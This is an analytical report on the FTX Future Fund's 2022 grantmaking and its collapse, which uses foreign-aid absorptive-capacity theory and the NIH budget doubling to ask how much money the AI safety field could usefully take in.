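# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grants and collapse as a test of how much money AI safety could absorb

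## What the Future Fund was and how much it gave

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in late February 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and shut down that November, when FTX went bankrupt. One of its causes was AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI systems. For about nine months the fund was one of the field's largest donors, and its staff were looking hard for ways to spend more. This makes it a rare test of absorptive capacity, which is how much new money a field can turn into good work in a given period before an additional dollar achieves too little.

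Published figures for the Future Fund as a whole range from about $90 million to $1 billion, and those for its AI work range from $20 million to $530 million. Most of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

### FTX, effective altruism and AI safety in early 2022

Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. According to the fund's launch announcement (FTX Future Fund, 2022), he decided at the age of twenty to "earn to give", making as much money as possible in order to give it all away. He became a trader and then founded FTX. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that estimates of his fortune at one point passed $22 billion. Caroline Ellison, who helped run his trading firm Alameda Research, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions.

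Earning to give came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh very heavily in present decisions because there may be so many future people. In a tweet about the new fund, quoted in Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Bankman-Fried said that billions of people are alive today, but that there are "trillions of people who could live great lives" if the present generation leaves a better world behind. Longtermist donors therefore concentrated on engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which could end human history early.

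AI safety was a small field at the time. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's donors, collects earlier estimates of its yearly spending, which were about $9 million in 2017, about $40 million from effective altruist sources in 2019, and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. These estimates cover work on risks from very advanced AI, but not subjects such as fairness and privacy. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The minimum the Future Fund planned to spend in its first year, across all its causes, was about twice what the whole AI safety field had been spending per year.

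### From launch to bankruptcy

The Future Fund launched on 28 February 2022. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion if it found enough outstanding opportunities. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had come from Open Philanthropy. He initially ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. Avital Balwit had joined them by June.

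The Future Fund described 2022 as a year of experiments. Its main goal was to test ways of giving that could later grow very large, and it was particularly keen on projects that might one day productively spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An open call for applications ran for three weeks and closed on 21 March. In early April the fund expanded its regranting program, which gave budgets to outside people (regrantors) who could recommend grants with only light review. It published its first report on the results in June.

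In November 2022, the news outlet CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of it, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues wrote in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be "unable to honor" many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

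### Announced, set aside, approved, paid

The $100 million to $1 billion that the Future Fund announced at its launch was not a binding commitment, and the fund qualified the upper figure with "in principle". The range is evidence only of how much the donors thought they could afford.

The fund reserved more than $100 million for its regrantors to use over a six-month trial. By mid-June they had granted about $31 million of it. Adding the whole reserve to the fund's grants would count that $31 million twice and include money that was never promised to anyone in particular.

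In this report, a commitment is a grant that the fund had promised or agreed to, whether or not it had paid the money. In its June report, the FTX Future Fund (2022) counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its own staff had found and judged 25 of these, worth $73 million. Another 168 came through regrantors, and the remaining 69, worth $26 million or $27 million (the June report gives both figures), came through the open call. Kahn reports that the total had reached $160 million by 1 September. The EA Forum wiki entry, *Future Fund*, instead gives a total of around $100 million, and *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* attributes the $160 million to the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent body, which also gave money through other channels.

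The fund approved about $132 million in its first four months and about $28 million over roughly the next two, so its monthly rate fell by more than half. Part of the reason may be that the open call was over and the staff had made the obvious large grants first. In June the fund had also mentioned a further $25 million of grants that it was likely to make soon. If those went through, they would account for nearly all of the $28 million.

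A disbursement is money that has reached the grantee. The Future Fund disbursed much less than it committed, for ordinary reasons. Large grants are often paid in installments. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, had a $5 million grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities and received the first installment in February 2022. The other two were due in April 2023 and April 2024, and both were on hold within days of the bankruptcy. Some grants on the Future Fund's list were never paid because the intended recipients declined them. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on global problems, but its trustees turned the offer down after their own checks. The research organization MITRE also declined to go ahead.

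Nobody seems to have published a full account of what the fund paid out. The best available evidence is in Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*, which cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. Subtracting that from the September total leaves about $70 million. The true figure would be higher if the fund approved much more in September and October. Shortly before the collapse, the FTX Foundation said that $90 million had gone out through the Future Fund, but it is unclear whether that meant cash or included later installments. A range of $70 million to $90 million fits both statements, but both are imprecise, and one rests on a single anonymous source.

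The fund approved more than its $100 million minimum in grants within four months, but it may never have paid out that much. The approvals are evidence of how many projects the staff could find that they considered worth funding, and FTX's later failure doesn't change that. The amount paid out limits how much work the money could have bought.

### How small the AI share was

People often remember the Future Fund as an AI safety funder. In its June figures AI came third by value.

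| Area of interest | Grants and investments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M | 26% |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M | 15% |
| Other | 17 | $16M | 12% |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M | 8% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M | 6% |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M | 5% |
| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3M | 2% |
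| Great power relations | 6 | $2M | 2% |
| Research that can help us improve | 4 | $1M | 1% |
| Space governance | 7 | under $1M | under 1% |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132M** | |

AI had more grants than any other area, but most were small. Regrantors made 60 of the 76, worth $11 million. The open call produced another 15, worth $5 million, including $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend). The fund's own staff made a single AI grant, of about $5 million. One regrantor grant gave $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit, for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. If the fund counted Ought under AI, as its description of the grant suggests, these two grants made up about half of the AI money. The other 74 averaged roughly $135,000, and many were much smaller,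 including more than twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to study or do research over the summer, mostly in AI safety.

Most of the money in the whole portfolio also went to large grants. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the $132 million, while the 119 grants under $50,000 totaled $2 million. The three largest that the report describes were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes its own grants; about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism for conferences, student groups and websites; and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a vaccine company. Together they totaled nearly twice the amount that went to AI.

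Other counts of the AI money are higher. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* puts the amount earmarked for AI safety at $30 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses the fund's own grants database and arrives at about $32 million for February through 1 August 2022. The fund kept making grants after the June report, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. If the extra $12 million came entirely from new AI grants, AI would have received more than 40% of the money the fund approved that summer, compared with 15% before.

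The rest of the difference probably comes from how grants were labeled. The fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an office for effective altruist organizations and LessWrong, a discussion site where much AI safety writing appears. The only staff-led grant under AI was about $5 million, so the Lightcone grant must be under another heading, almost certainly "Effective altruism". A count of AI safety funding could reasonably include it, along with some of the support for student groups and talented young people, a number of whom were heading for AI safety careers. Regardless of the $1 billion from the launch, the fund had committed about $20 million to AI by June on a strict count, and a little over $30 million by August on a broader one.

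### The Anthropic stake

The $530 million figure has a different origin, a New York Times count cited in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. By that count, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organizations connected with AI. But $500 million of it went to one company, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was then about a year old. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, according to *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*. The remaining $30 million or so agrees with the broader counts of the Future Fund's AI grants.

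The $500 million bought shares, which could be resold, unlike a grant that the recipient has spent. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the whole stake in 2024, in two main rounds, for roughly $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

The Anthropic stake should be counted separately when judging how much money AI safety could absorb. It took one decision about one company, which could use the money for the computing power and staff that any commercial AI developer needs. A young AI company's ability to take in half a billion dollars is very little evidence of whether seventy small research groups could have used the same sum. The Future Fund's own $132 million was not entirely grants either, since it included the HelixNano investment and $1 million for a stake in Manifold Markets, a prediction market company.

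### What other funders gave AI safety in 2022

How much the Future Fund's AI money mattered depends on how much other funding was available, which is easy to misjudge badly. A comment on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a compilation of public grant records, said the Future Fund had already given AI $20 million that year, against Open Philanthropy's $1.8 million. The compiler replied that this gap was an artifact. Open Philanthropy filed its AI grants under two nested headings, "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the downloadable file kept only one heading per grant. One award of over $13 million from March 2022 carried both headings, and the file listed it only as "Longtermism". Open Philanthropy also published its grants months after making them, so by late summer the public record ran only to about June.

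Open Philanthropy's individual grant pages give a better picture. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) puts one batch of April awards at about $14.5 million. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists $1.84 million for eleven doctoral students the same month. *AI Impacts* (2022) lists $364,893 for a research group in June, and *Center for AI Safety* (2022) lists $5.16 million in November for a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers. These four total nearly $22 million, which is the minimum for the year. The March award would raise the total to about $35 million, unless it is an early entry for the April batch.

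The two funders were therefore giving on the same scale. The Future Fund reached that scale from nothing in about half a year, and while it lasted it may have nearly doubled the grant money available to the field. The two also funded some of the same organizations. The Future Fund promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers. According to Nover in *Hard Numbers*, FTX gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022, which was more than Open Philanthropy awarded the center that November.

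The remaining donors were smaller. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019. About $30 million of that was given in 2023, so the fund gave at most $23 million in 2022, and probably much less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specializes in small grants to individuals, had given AI safety about $10 million since 2017, including some $4.3 million in 2023. AI companies also funded their own safety research. The same survey roughly estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. That estimate was made somewhat after 2022 and is based on rough team sizes and salaries.

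These figures are all rough. Grant databases record the whole of an award in the month of the decision, even when the money is for several years. The $1.84 million for doctoral students and an $11 million award to a Berkeley research center in 2021 each covered five years. A funder's yearly total can therefore rise or fall without any change in what its grantees have to spend. Small donors and most university money are missing. The survey also excludes the largest single gift in the field's history up to then, $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks, received in 2021. The Future Fund's entry counts promised grants, some of which FTX never paid.

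## What absorptive capacity means and what would test it

The Future Fund approved $132 million of grants in four months. Whether AI safety could absorb its share of that money depends on what the grants achieved. The speed of approval doesn't show this, because a funder can approve bad grants quickly.

Absorptive capacity is a rate, measured in dollars per year, so a sum of money can't be compared with it without knowing the period over which it is spent. A field might use $50 million well over five years but waste most of it if it were all spent in one. The limit depends on what the next dollar (the marginal dollar) achieves, not the average dollar. A sensible funder makes its best grants first, so its last grants are usually its worst. Its grants can therefore look excellent on average even if the last $10 million should not have been spent.

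### Origins in foreign aid

Absorptive capacity is an idea from the economics of poor countries. Adler (1965), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as the amount of investment a country can make at an acceptable rate of return, given its existing supply of "co-operant factors", the other inputs that investment requires, such as trained workers, managers, and engineers who can prepare projects. Over time, a country can train more engineers, so Adler expected capacity to be larger in the long run than in the short run. He suggested that short-run capacity, in practice, amounts to the projects that are ready to start.

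Adler warned against inferring capacity from the amount invested. Investment may rise simply because more foreign money has arrived, and some of that money may go into mistaken projects that earn less than the acceptable return. The Future Fund's total is weak evidence of capacity for the same reason. Adler also pointed out that the value of extra money does not always decline smoothly. A large hydroelectric plant may earn a poor return until someone builds an aluminum smelter to buy its power, so funding both may earn a better return than funding either alone. Similarly, a research training program may be worth little if nobody can afford to employ its graduates.

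Clemens and Radelet (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, studied how much aid a country can absorb when the US government was planning to give as much as $5 billion a year to a small group of poor countries. They defined the saturation point as the point where another dollar of aid does no good. A country reaches its absorptive capacity earlier, when the return on another dollar falls to the lowest level the donor will accept.

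Some 1995 estimates by Hadjimichael and colleagues for 31 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, which Clemens and Radelet list, show how far apart the two can be. If A is aid as a percentage of a country's GDP, these estimates put its contribution to yearly growth, in percentage points, at

0.098A − 0.002A²

One more unit of aid therefore adds 0.098 − 0.004A points of growth, which reaches zero when aid (A) is 24.5% of GDP. A donor who wants at least 0.05 points of growth from the next unit (an arbitrary figure) would stop at 12% of GDP, less than half the saturation point. Most of the studies that Clemens and Radelet collected imply saturation points between 15% and 45% of GDP, a range the two treated as a rough indication. Their working paper, *The Millennium Challenge Account*, concluded that the amount of money alone was unlikely to overwhelm most of the countries in the plan, so a large increase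 does not automatically exceed capacity.

Clemens and Radelet called the acceptable minimum a matter of judgment. One option they discussed is to stop giving to a country once the next dollar would do more good in another. For a grantmaker, the corresponding minimum is the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. AI safety can therefore absorb more from a donor who thinks AI is by far the most urgent problem than from one who sees good alternatives. Two people could agree on what every Future Fund grant achieved and still disagree about whether the fund gave too much.

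Researchers who study companies use "absorptive capacity" to describe how firms absorb knowledge, not how many dollars they can absorb per year. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. For the Future Fund, the foreign aid sense fits.

Still, Cohen and Levinthal's account of the source of this ability helps to explain why a research field cannot expand very quickly. They argued that the ability depends largely on what people in the firm already know, because learning is cumulative and brief exposure to a subject is not enough. An expert who follows outside work closely is of limited use if colleagues lack the background to understand it. A field that hires many newcomers at once is likely to have the same problem.

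### Room for more funding, funding gaps and spending speed

Room for more funding is how much more money a single organization could use well, given its current plans. A research group that wants to hire three people at $200,000 each has room for $600,000 a year. Adding up these figures across a field does not give the field's absorptive capacity. The total is too high if five groups all hope to hire the same three people, and it may be too low because it leaves out groups that nobody has founded yet.

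A funding gap is the difference between what an organization wants to spend and what it has raised. The gap can be very large even if filling it would do little good, because an organization can budget for more than it can spend well.

How fast a funder can spend depends on its own staff and procedures. A slow funder may spend much less than the field could absorb, and a careless one can easily spend more. Clemens and Radelet noted that donors often cause what looks like a recipient's failure to absorb aid. Some poor countries host hundreds of donor delegations a year, which take up the time of their most capable officials. But a shortage of grantmakers can also limit what the field can absorb. If nobody can tell good proposals from bad ones, the next dollar does less good, however many good researchers are waiting.

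### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A field spends $100 million a year and employs 500 people, so each person costs $200,000 a year, including office space and computing. It then receives an extra $50 million, enough to employ 250 more people for a year. Newcomers spend their first year in training, when they produce nothing useful and each take up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. After that they are as productive as anyone else.

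If a field of 500 experienced people hires 250 newcomers for one year and the money then stops, the field ends up worse off than if it had never received the money. The newcomers spend the whole year in training, and supervising them takes up the time of 50 experienced people. The field gets 450 person-years of work done instead of 500, and then has to let the newcomers go just as they become useful.

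The result changes with the length of the grants and the speed of training. Let L be the number of years that a grant pays for and T the number of years that training takes, with L at least as long as T. Each newcomer does L − T years of useful work and costs colleagues 0.2T years. The $50 million can pay for 250/L people, so the field's total gain, in years of work, is

250 × (1 − 1.2T/L)

Only the ratio of training time to grant length matters.

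| Length of grants | Training time | People hired | Change in years of work | Cost per extra year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 250 | −50 | no gain |
| 1 year | 3 months | 250 | +175 | $286,000 |
| 2 years | 1 year | 125 | +100 | $500,000 |
| 5 years | 1 year | 50 | +190 | $263,000 |

Suppose funders will pay up to $300,000 for an extra year of work. If training takes a year, the field can absorb the $50 million as five-year grants, which come to $10 million a year, but not as one-year or two-year grants. If training takes three months, it can absorb all of it in one year.

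Reserves can substitute for longer grants. If the funder gives the $50 million in one year but lets the recipients save some of it, they can hire 125 people and set aside $25 million to pay them for a second year. The result is a gain of 100 years of work instead of a loss of 50. If the field also had $50 million in savings of its own, it could hire all 250 people and use those savings to pay them for a second year, gaining 200 years of work in total. But it would have spent $100 million, and there would be no savings left to support the original 500 people.

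Suppose the extra $50 million arrives every year for five years. The field hires the same 250 people just as fast and has the same bad first year. But over the five years it gains 950 years of work for $250 million, or about $263,000 per year of work, which is within the limit. The one-year version was a waste because the money stopped, not because the field hired too fast.

Even with steady funding, the field in the example could receive more money than it could absorb. If the newcomers were only half as productive as their colleagues after training, the gain over five years would be 450 years of work, at about $556,000 per year of work.

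### The doubling of the NIH budget

Something like this happened on a much larger scale at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. In 1998 a coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the results. The yearly budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. It grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and then not at all. By 2007 inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about 11%.

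The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for one senior scientist's research team. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for new R01 projects:

| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award | Applications per award won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,348 | 1.6 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,426 | 1.7 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $359,911 | 2.0 |
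| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $382,782 | 2.1 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the number of NIH awards rose by 30%, while the average award rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation. The NIH therefore spent more of the increase on making grants bigger than on making more of them. It funded about the same share of applications throughout, but this doesn't show that it kept its standards, because it was receiving a quarter more applications and the additional ones may not have been as good.

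Laboratories quickly took on many more postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate, and a large part of the increase came from abroad. The number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. When the budget stopped growing, the people who had trained during the boom were competing for very few permanent positions. Scientists afraid of losing their laboratories applied for grants again and again, so applications rose even as awards fell. The NIH's own research institutes lost 9% of their senior investigators.

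Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to see any increase in scientific output that they could credit to the doubling. Biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, as they had before, and the share of American science articles in biology and medicine did not rise. They also cite a 2007 study by Jacob and Lefgren, which compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one and found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published.

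Jacob and Lefgren's method comes close to measuring the value of the marginal grant, which is the least valuable grant a funder still makes. But their data run from 1980 to 2000, so the data mostly cover the years before the NIH's budget doubled and cannot show that its marginal grants got worse. Article counts also don't measure quality. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that, without knowing what would have happened otherwise, they could not rule out that the money had produced more and better science. They thought the evidence was consistent with a slower increase having achieved more, which is probably as much as these data can support.

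The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other academic research, is a rough comparison. Its budget grew more modestly, yet its success rate fell from 30% in 1997 to 21% in 2006, and successful scientists went from submitting 1.7 proposals per award to 2.2. The NSF had chosen to make larger grants, and the number of proposals had grown much faster than the number of awards. Competition for grants can therefore intensify without a large surge of money beforehand. The oversupply of postdocs at the NIH also began in the early 1980s, long before the doubling.

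### How fast growth can do harm

Freeman and Van Reenen's main argument against rapid increases is that the cost of expanding rises faster than the size of the expansion. Building five new laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times the disruption of building one. Many economic models assume that such costs grow with the square of the change, in which case hiring 250 people in one year causes five times the total disruption of hiring 50 a year for five years. Freeman and Van Reenen assumed the rising cost rather than estimating it from the NIH's experience, though they cite several studies which found that expanding research is costly compared with other kinds of investment.

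They also used a simple equation for the number of working researchers:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

Here K(t) is the number of researchers this year, I(t) is the number of new recruits, and δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. If the invented field of 500 people loses a tenth every year, it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. To grow to 750 in one year, it has to recruit 300 people. After that, it needs only 75 a year to stay at 750. Recruitment therefore falls by three quarters even if funding stays at its new level. Anyone who started training during the boom finds most of the openings gone.

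Rapid growth can therefore lead to a painful slowdown even without a budget cut. At the NIH, a real cut made the slowdown worse. Freeman and Van Reenen wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter 2008 article in Issues in Science and Technology, that "the big problem with a sharp acceleration of spending occurs when it ends." Among other remedies, they proposed adding a little extra money to each grant, which universities would have to save to support researchers once budgets leveled off.

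### The argument about the Future Fund

The case that the Future Fund gave AI safety more than it could absorb has four premises:

1. Money for AI safety rose sharply in 2022.
2. The supply of people who could judge grants, of projects worth funding and of trained researchers could not rise as fast.
3. The marginal grant therefore got worse.
4. The damage after the collapse shows that the field had not absorbed the money.

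The increase in the first premise has to be in total funding from all donors. Clemens and Radelet give the example of a country that receives $300 million more from the United States but loses $100 million from other donors, who think it now has enough, so it has only $200 million more to absorb. If other AI safety funders held back in 2022 because the Future Fund had arrived, the total increase was smaller than the fund's own grants.

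The third premise doesn't follow from the first two. A field with a backlog of good projects and underemployed researchers can take in a lot of money before its marginal grant gets noticeably worse. To show that the field had passed its absorptive capacity, someone would need evidence that the marginal grant had fallen below the funding bar. A decline in quality alone would not be enough, because the marginal grant nearly always gets worse when a budget grows, since funders take the best opportunities first.

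The fourth premise is the weakest, because the damage may have come from the end of the funding and had little to do with how fast it had grown. Organizations that had hired sensibly, based on grants they had good reason to expect, would still have had to lay people off when FTX went bankrupt. In the invented example, the same 250 hires are a waste of money if the funding lasts one year but a reasonable use of it if the funding lasts five. Layoffs and abandoned projects after November 2022 would be expected under either explanation.

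The two readings differ about what was happening before the bankruptcy. If speed was the problem, the later and less certain grants should have been poor even while money was plentiful, and they would have stayed poor if FTX had survived. If the stop in funding was the problem, those grants should have been about as good as earlier ones, and the harm should have been greatest among people who depended on money that never came. Grantees who had received their full grant and could keep it should have done reasonably well.

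Both readings could be partly right. Hiring fast and holding few reserves makes any later loss of funding more damaging. But a field could do both and still spend every dollar on good work, in which case the problem would be poor planning for risk rather than limited absorptive capacity.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would measure the quality of the marginal grants, because an average over the whole portfolio could hide a long tail of bad ones. One approach would be to pick out the grants that the fund's staff were least sure about when they approved them, and ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which grants those were. The test should also consider prices, because Clemens and Radelet thought a shortage of capacity would show up as higher costs and weaker results in new projects. If new money mainly raises the salaries of people who would have done the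 same work anyway, the field has absorbed little of it.

The test would also need enough time. The Future Fund lasted about nine months, and many of its grants had run for less than half a year when it closed. A summer grant to a student may not show its value until the student becomes a researcher several years later. Anyone judging the results at the end of 2022 could have seen only what Adler would call short-run capacity.

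A test would also need a comparison group. The best candidates would be applicants who narrowly missed a Future Fund grant, as in Jacob and Lefgren's study, provided someone tracked what they did next. Grants that other AI safety funders made in the same months would be a cruder alternative, because those funders had different tastes and may have attracted different applicants. Without some comparison, it would be easy to blame the surge for problems the field already had, as the NSF's falling success rate shows.

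Finally, a clean test would have no other large shock in the same period. FTX went bankrupt in the same year that Open Philanthropy's assets fell, so data from 2023 mix the effects of both with any effect of having grown too fast. Evidence from before November 2022 avoids most of this problem, because grantees were still making decisions assuming the money would last.

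## How fast the fund could find and judge grants

Finding projects, judging them and deciding how much to give each one takes time from people with good judgment, and the Future Fund began with a staff of four. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), they wrote that they had no specialist program officers and would start with decentralized methods, which might produce many grants for little of their own time. Four months later they had approved 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, or about 65 grants and $33 million for each of the four.

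The fund evaluated grants quickly by relying on other people's judgment. In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Beckstead (2022) responded to worries that the fund was spending too fast and with too little oversight. He wrote that it relied on its regrantors and more than a dozen outside advisers, and that Open Philanthropy staff had helped a great deal. Open Philanthropy's help added less to the field's capacity to evaluate grants than it might seem, because working on Future Fund applications left its staff less time for their own grants. The regrantors probably added more, since the fund favored people who didn't already have easy access to grant money.

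*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) gives separate figures for each of the fund's three channels. The averages and shares here are calculated from those figures.

| Channel | Grants | Total | Average | Share of grants | Share of money | AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | $185,000 | 64% | 23% | 60 ($11M) |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | $390,000 | 26% | 20% | 15 ($5M) |
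| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | $2.9M | 10% | 55% | 1 ($5M) |

Most of the grants came through regrantors, but sixteen staff-led grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $71 million, over half of the money the fund approved. A funder can approve $100 million quickly if it is willing to make a few dozen grants of $500,000 or more, as the Future Fund did across its three channels.

AI safety had few projects of that size. The 75 AI grants that came through regrantors and the open call averaged about $213,000. At that average, spending $100 million on AI safety would take about 470 grants, nearly twice as many as the fund made across all its areas in four months.

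### Regranting

Large funders miss some opportunities because they don't know the people involved, and the Future Fund hoped its regrantors would know them. It tested the regranting program on about 20 people from late February, then expanded it to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budgets but could suggest grants through a short form. Unspent budgets would expire at the end of the six-month trial.

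A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it, chose an amount and sent the fund a recommendation. The staff mainly checked whether the grant could do harm, whether the regrantor had a conflict of interest, and how the grant might affect the effective altruism community. If they found no problem, they normally approved it, usually within 72 hours. One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student, and proposed paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, so Leach could take it instead of a pending offer from a law firm.

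The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later funded projects that the regrantor had funded first. The fund could also top up the budgets of regrantors whose grants it liked. Paying for volume encourages regrantors to make more grants, and the fund could correct for this only by judging quality, which takes years for research. Paying for follow-up funding rewards regrantors for predicting what the staff will like, although one purpose of the program was to find projects the staff would overlook.

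Comments on *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* (Deogin, 2022), a forum discussion that began days after FTX went bankrupt, offer a little evidence that regrantors did try to guess what the fund would approve. One commenter recalled a regrantor who seemed stressed and was choosing whatever the staff were most likely to accept. Another, a former grant recommender, reported that the fund approved 11 of their 21 suggestions but only 32% of the money requested, so the rejected suggestions were on average more than twice as large as the approved ones. This is one person's record, and people with their own budgets probably had more of their grants approved.

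Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about whether regrantors had any real control over the money. Many people could look for grants, but the final decision stayed with about five staff members, who could veto any grant. The staff used the veto mostly to screen out grants that might do harm, so regrantors still had a good deal of influence over what the fund supported.

By mid-June regrantors had used at most 31% of the money set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. Regrantors had spent an average of roughly $12 million a month since early April, and would have needed to spend almost $20 million a month to use up the rest by the end of September.

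The fund reviewed regrantors' proposals in about three days, so its review can't have been what kept them from spending more. Regrantors worked part-time, and most had been in the program for only ten weeks or so. Some may have looked for good grants and not found any. The unspent money is a mildly good sign about the quality of the grants they did make, because their budgets were expiring and their pay depended partly on grant volume, which gave them reasons to spend faster.

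Most of the fund's AI grants came through this channel. So for most AI projects, an outside regrantor was the main judge of whether the work was worth funding, and the fund's staff checked for possible harm.

### The open call

The open call invited anyone to apply for any amount. The fund published a long list of projects it wanted to see, kept the form short and advertised heavily on Twitter. In three weeks it received more than 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69, or 4%. Applications that fit the fund's main interests had a much higher acceptance rate, but the fund did not publish a separate rate for AI.

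Two people read each application, according to Beckstead, and at least two further experts looked at most of those that the fund eventually supported. If each reading took ten minutes (an invented figure), reading 1,700 applications twice would take about 570 hours, while four people working full-time have only 320 hours in two weeks. At that pace, the fund could not have kept to its schedule without outside readers.

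The first reader gave each application a score out of ten. Beckstead and colleagues reported that 43% scored at least 4, and that the fund supported 9% of those. Some 20% scored at least 6, and the fund supported 18% of those. These percentages imply roughly the following numbers:

| First reader's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 340 | 61 | 18% |
| 4 to below 6 | 390 | 5 | 1% |
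| Below 4 | 970 | 3 | under 1% |

The published percentages are rounded, so the numbers of funded applications in the two lower rows could be off by several. Even so, almost nine in ten of the funded applications came from the fifth that the first readers liked best. A quick first reading could therefore rule out most applications while losing few grants the fund wanted to make. These figures don't show that the first readers were right about which projects were good, because a low score probably meant that an application received less attention afterwards, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

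The staff could quickly reject most applications because they had little to do with the fund's goals, and could quickly approve some of the best. They spent much of their time debating borderline cases. This is an inefficient use of time. A grant right at the funding bar is worth about as much as the best other use of the money, so a wrong decision loses little on average. A long debate is worthwhile only if it might reveal that the project is much better than it looks or that it could do harm. Beckstead and colleagues said they would consider spending less time on borderline applications in a future call.

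Deciding borderline grants quickly would be a sensible way to save time, but these are the marginal grants, which matter most for judging how much money AI safety can absorb. A funder that decides them quickly will know least about them.

The fund aimed to decide on most applications within 14 days and roughly managed it. About 200 applications, or 12%, took longer because they were complicated, late, expensive or in unfamiliar fields. About 30 were still open a month after the deadline, Beckstead told an applicant in the comments on the launch announcement. The fund seems to have overlooked a few applicants entirely. One wrote in July to ask whether hearing nothing for months after applying meant a rejection.

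Speed and a small staff may also have affected who received grants. Before the deadline, a commenter called MatthiasSa warned that a small team judging many short proposals quickly might rely on applicants' reputations, which would favor elite universities and well-known effective altruist organizations. Most of the applications that interested the fund came from people already working in its areas or from the effective altruism community. This could reflect that bias or a better understanding of what the fund wanted, and the published figures are not enough to tell which.

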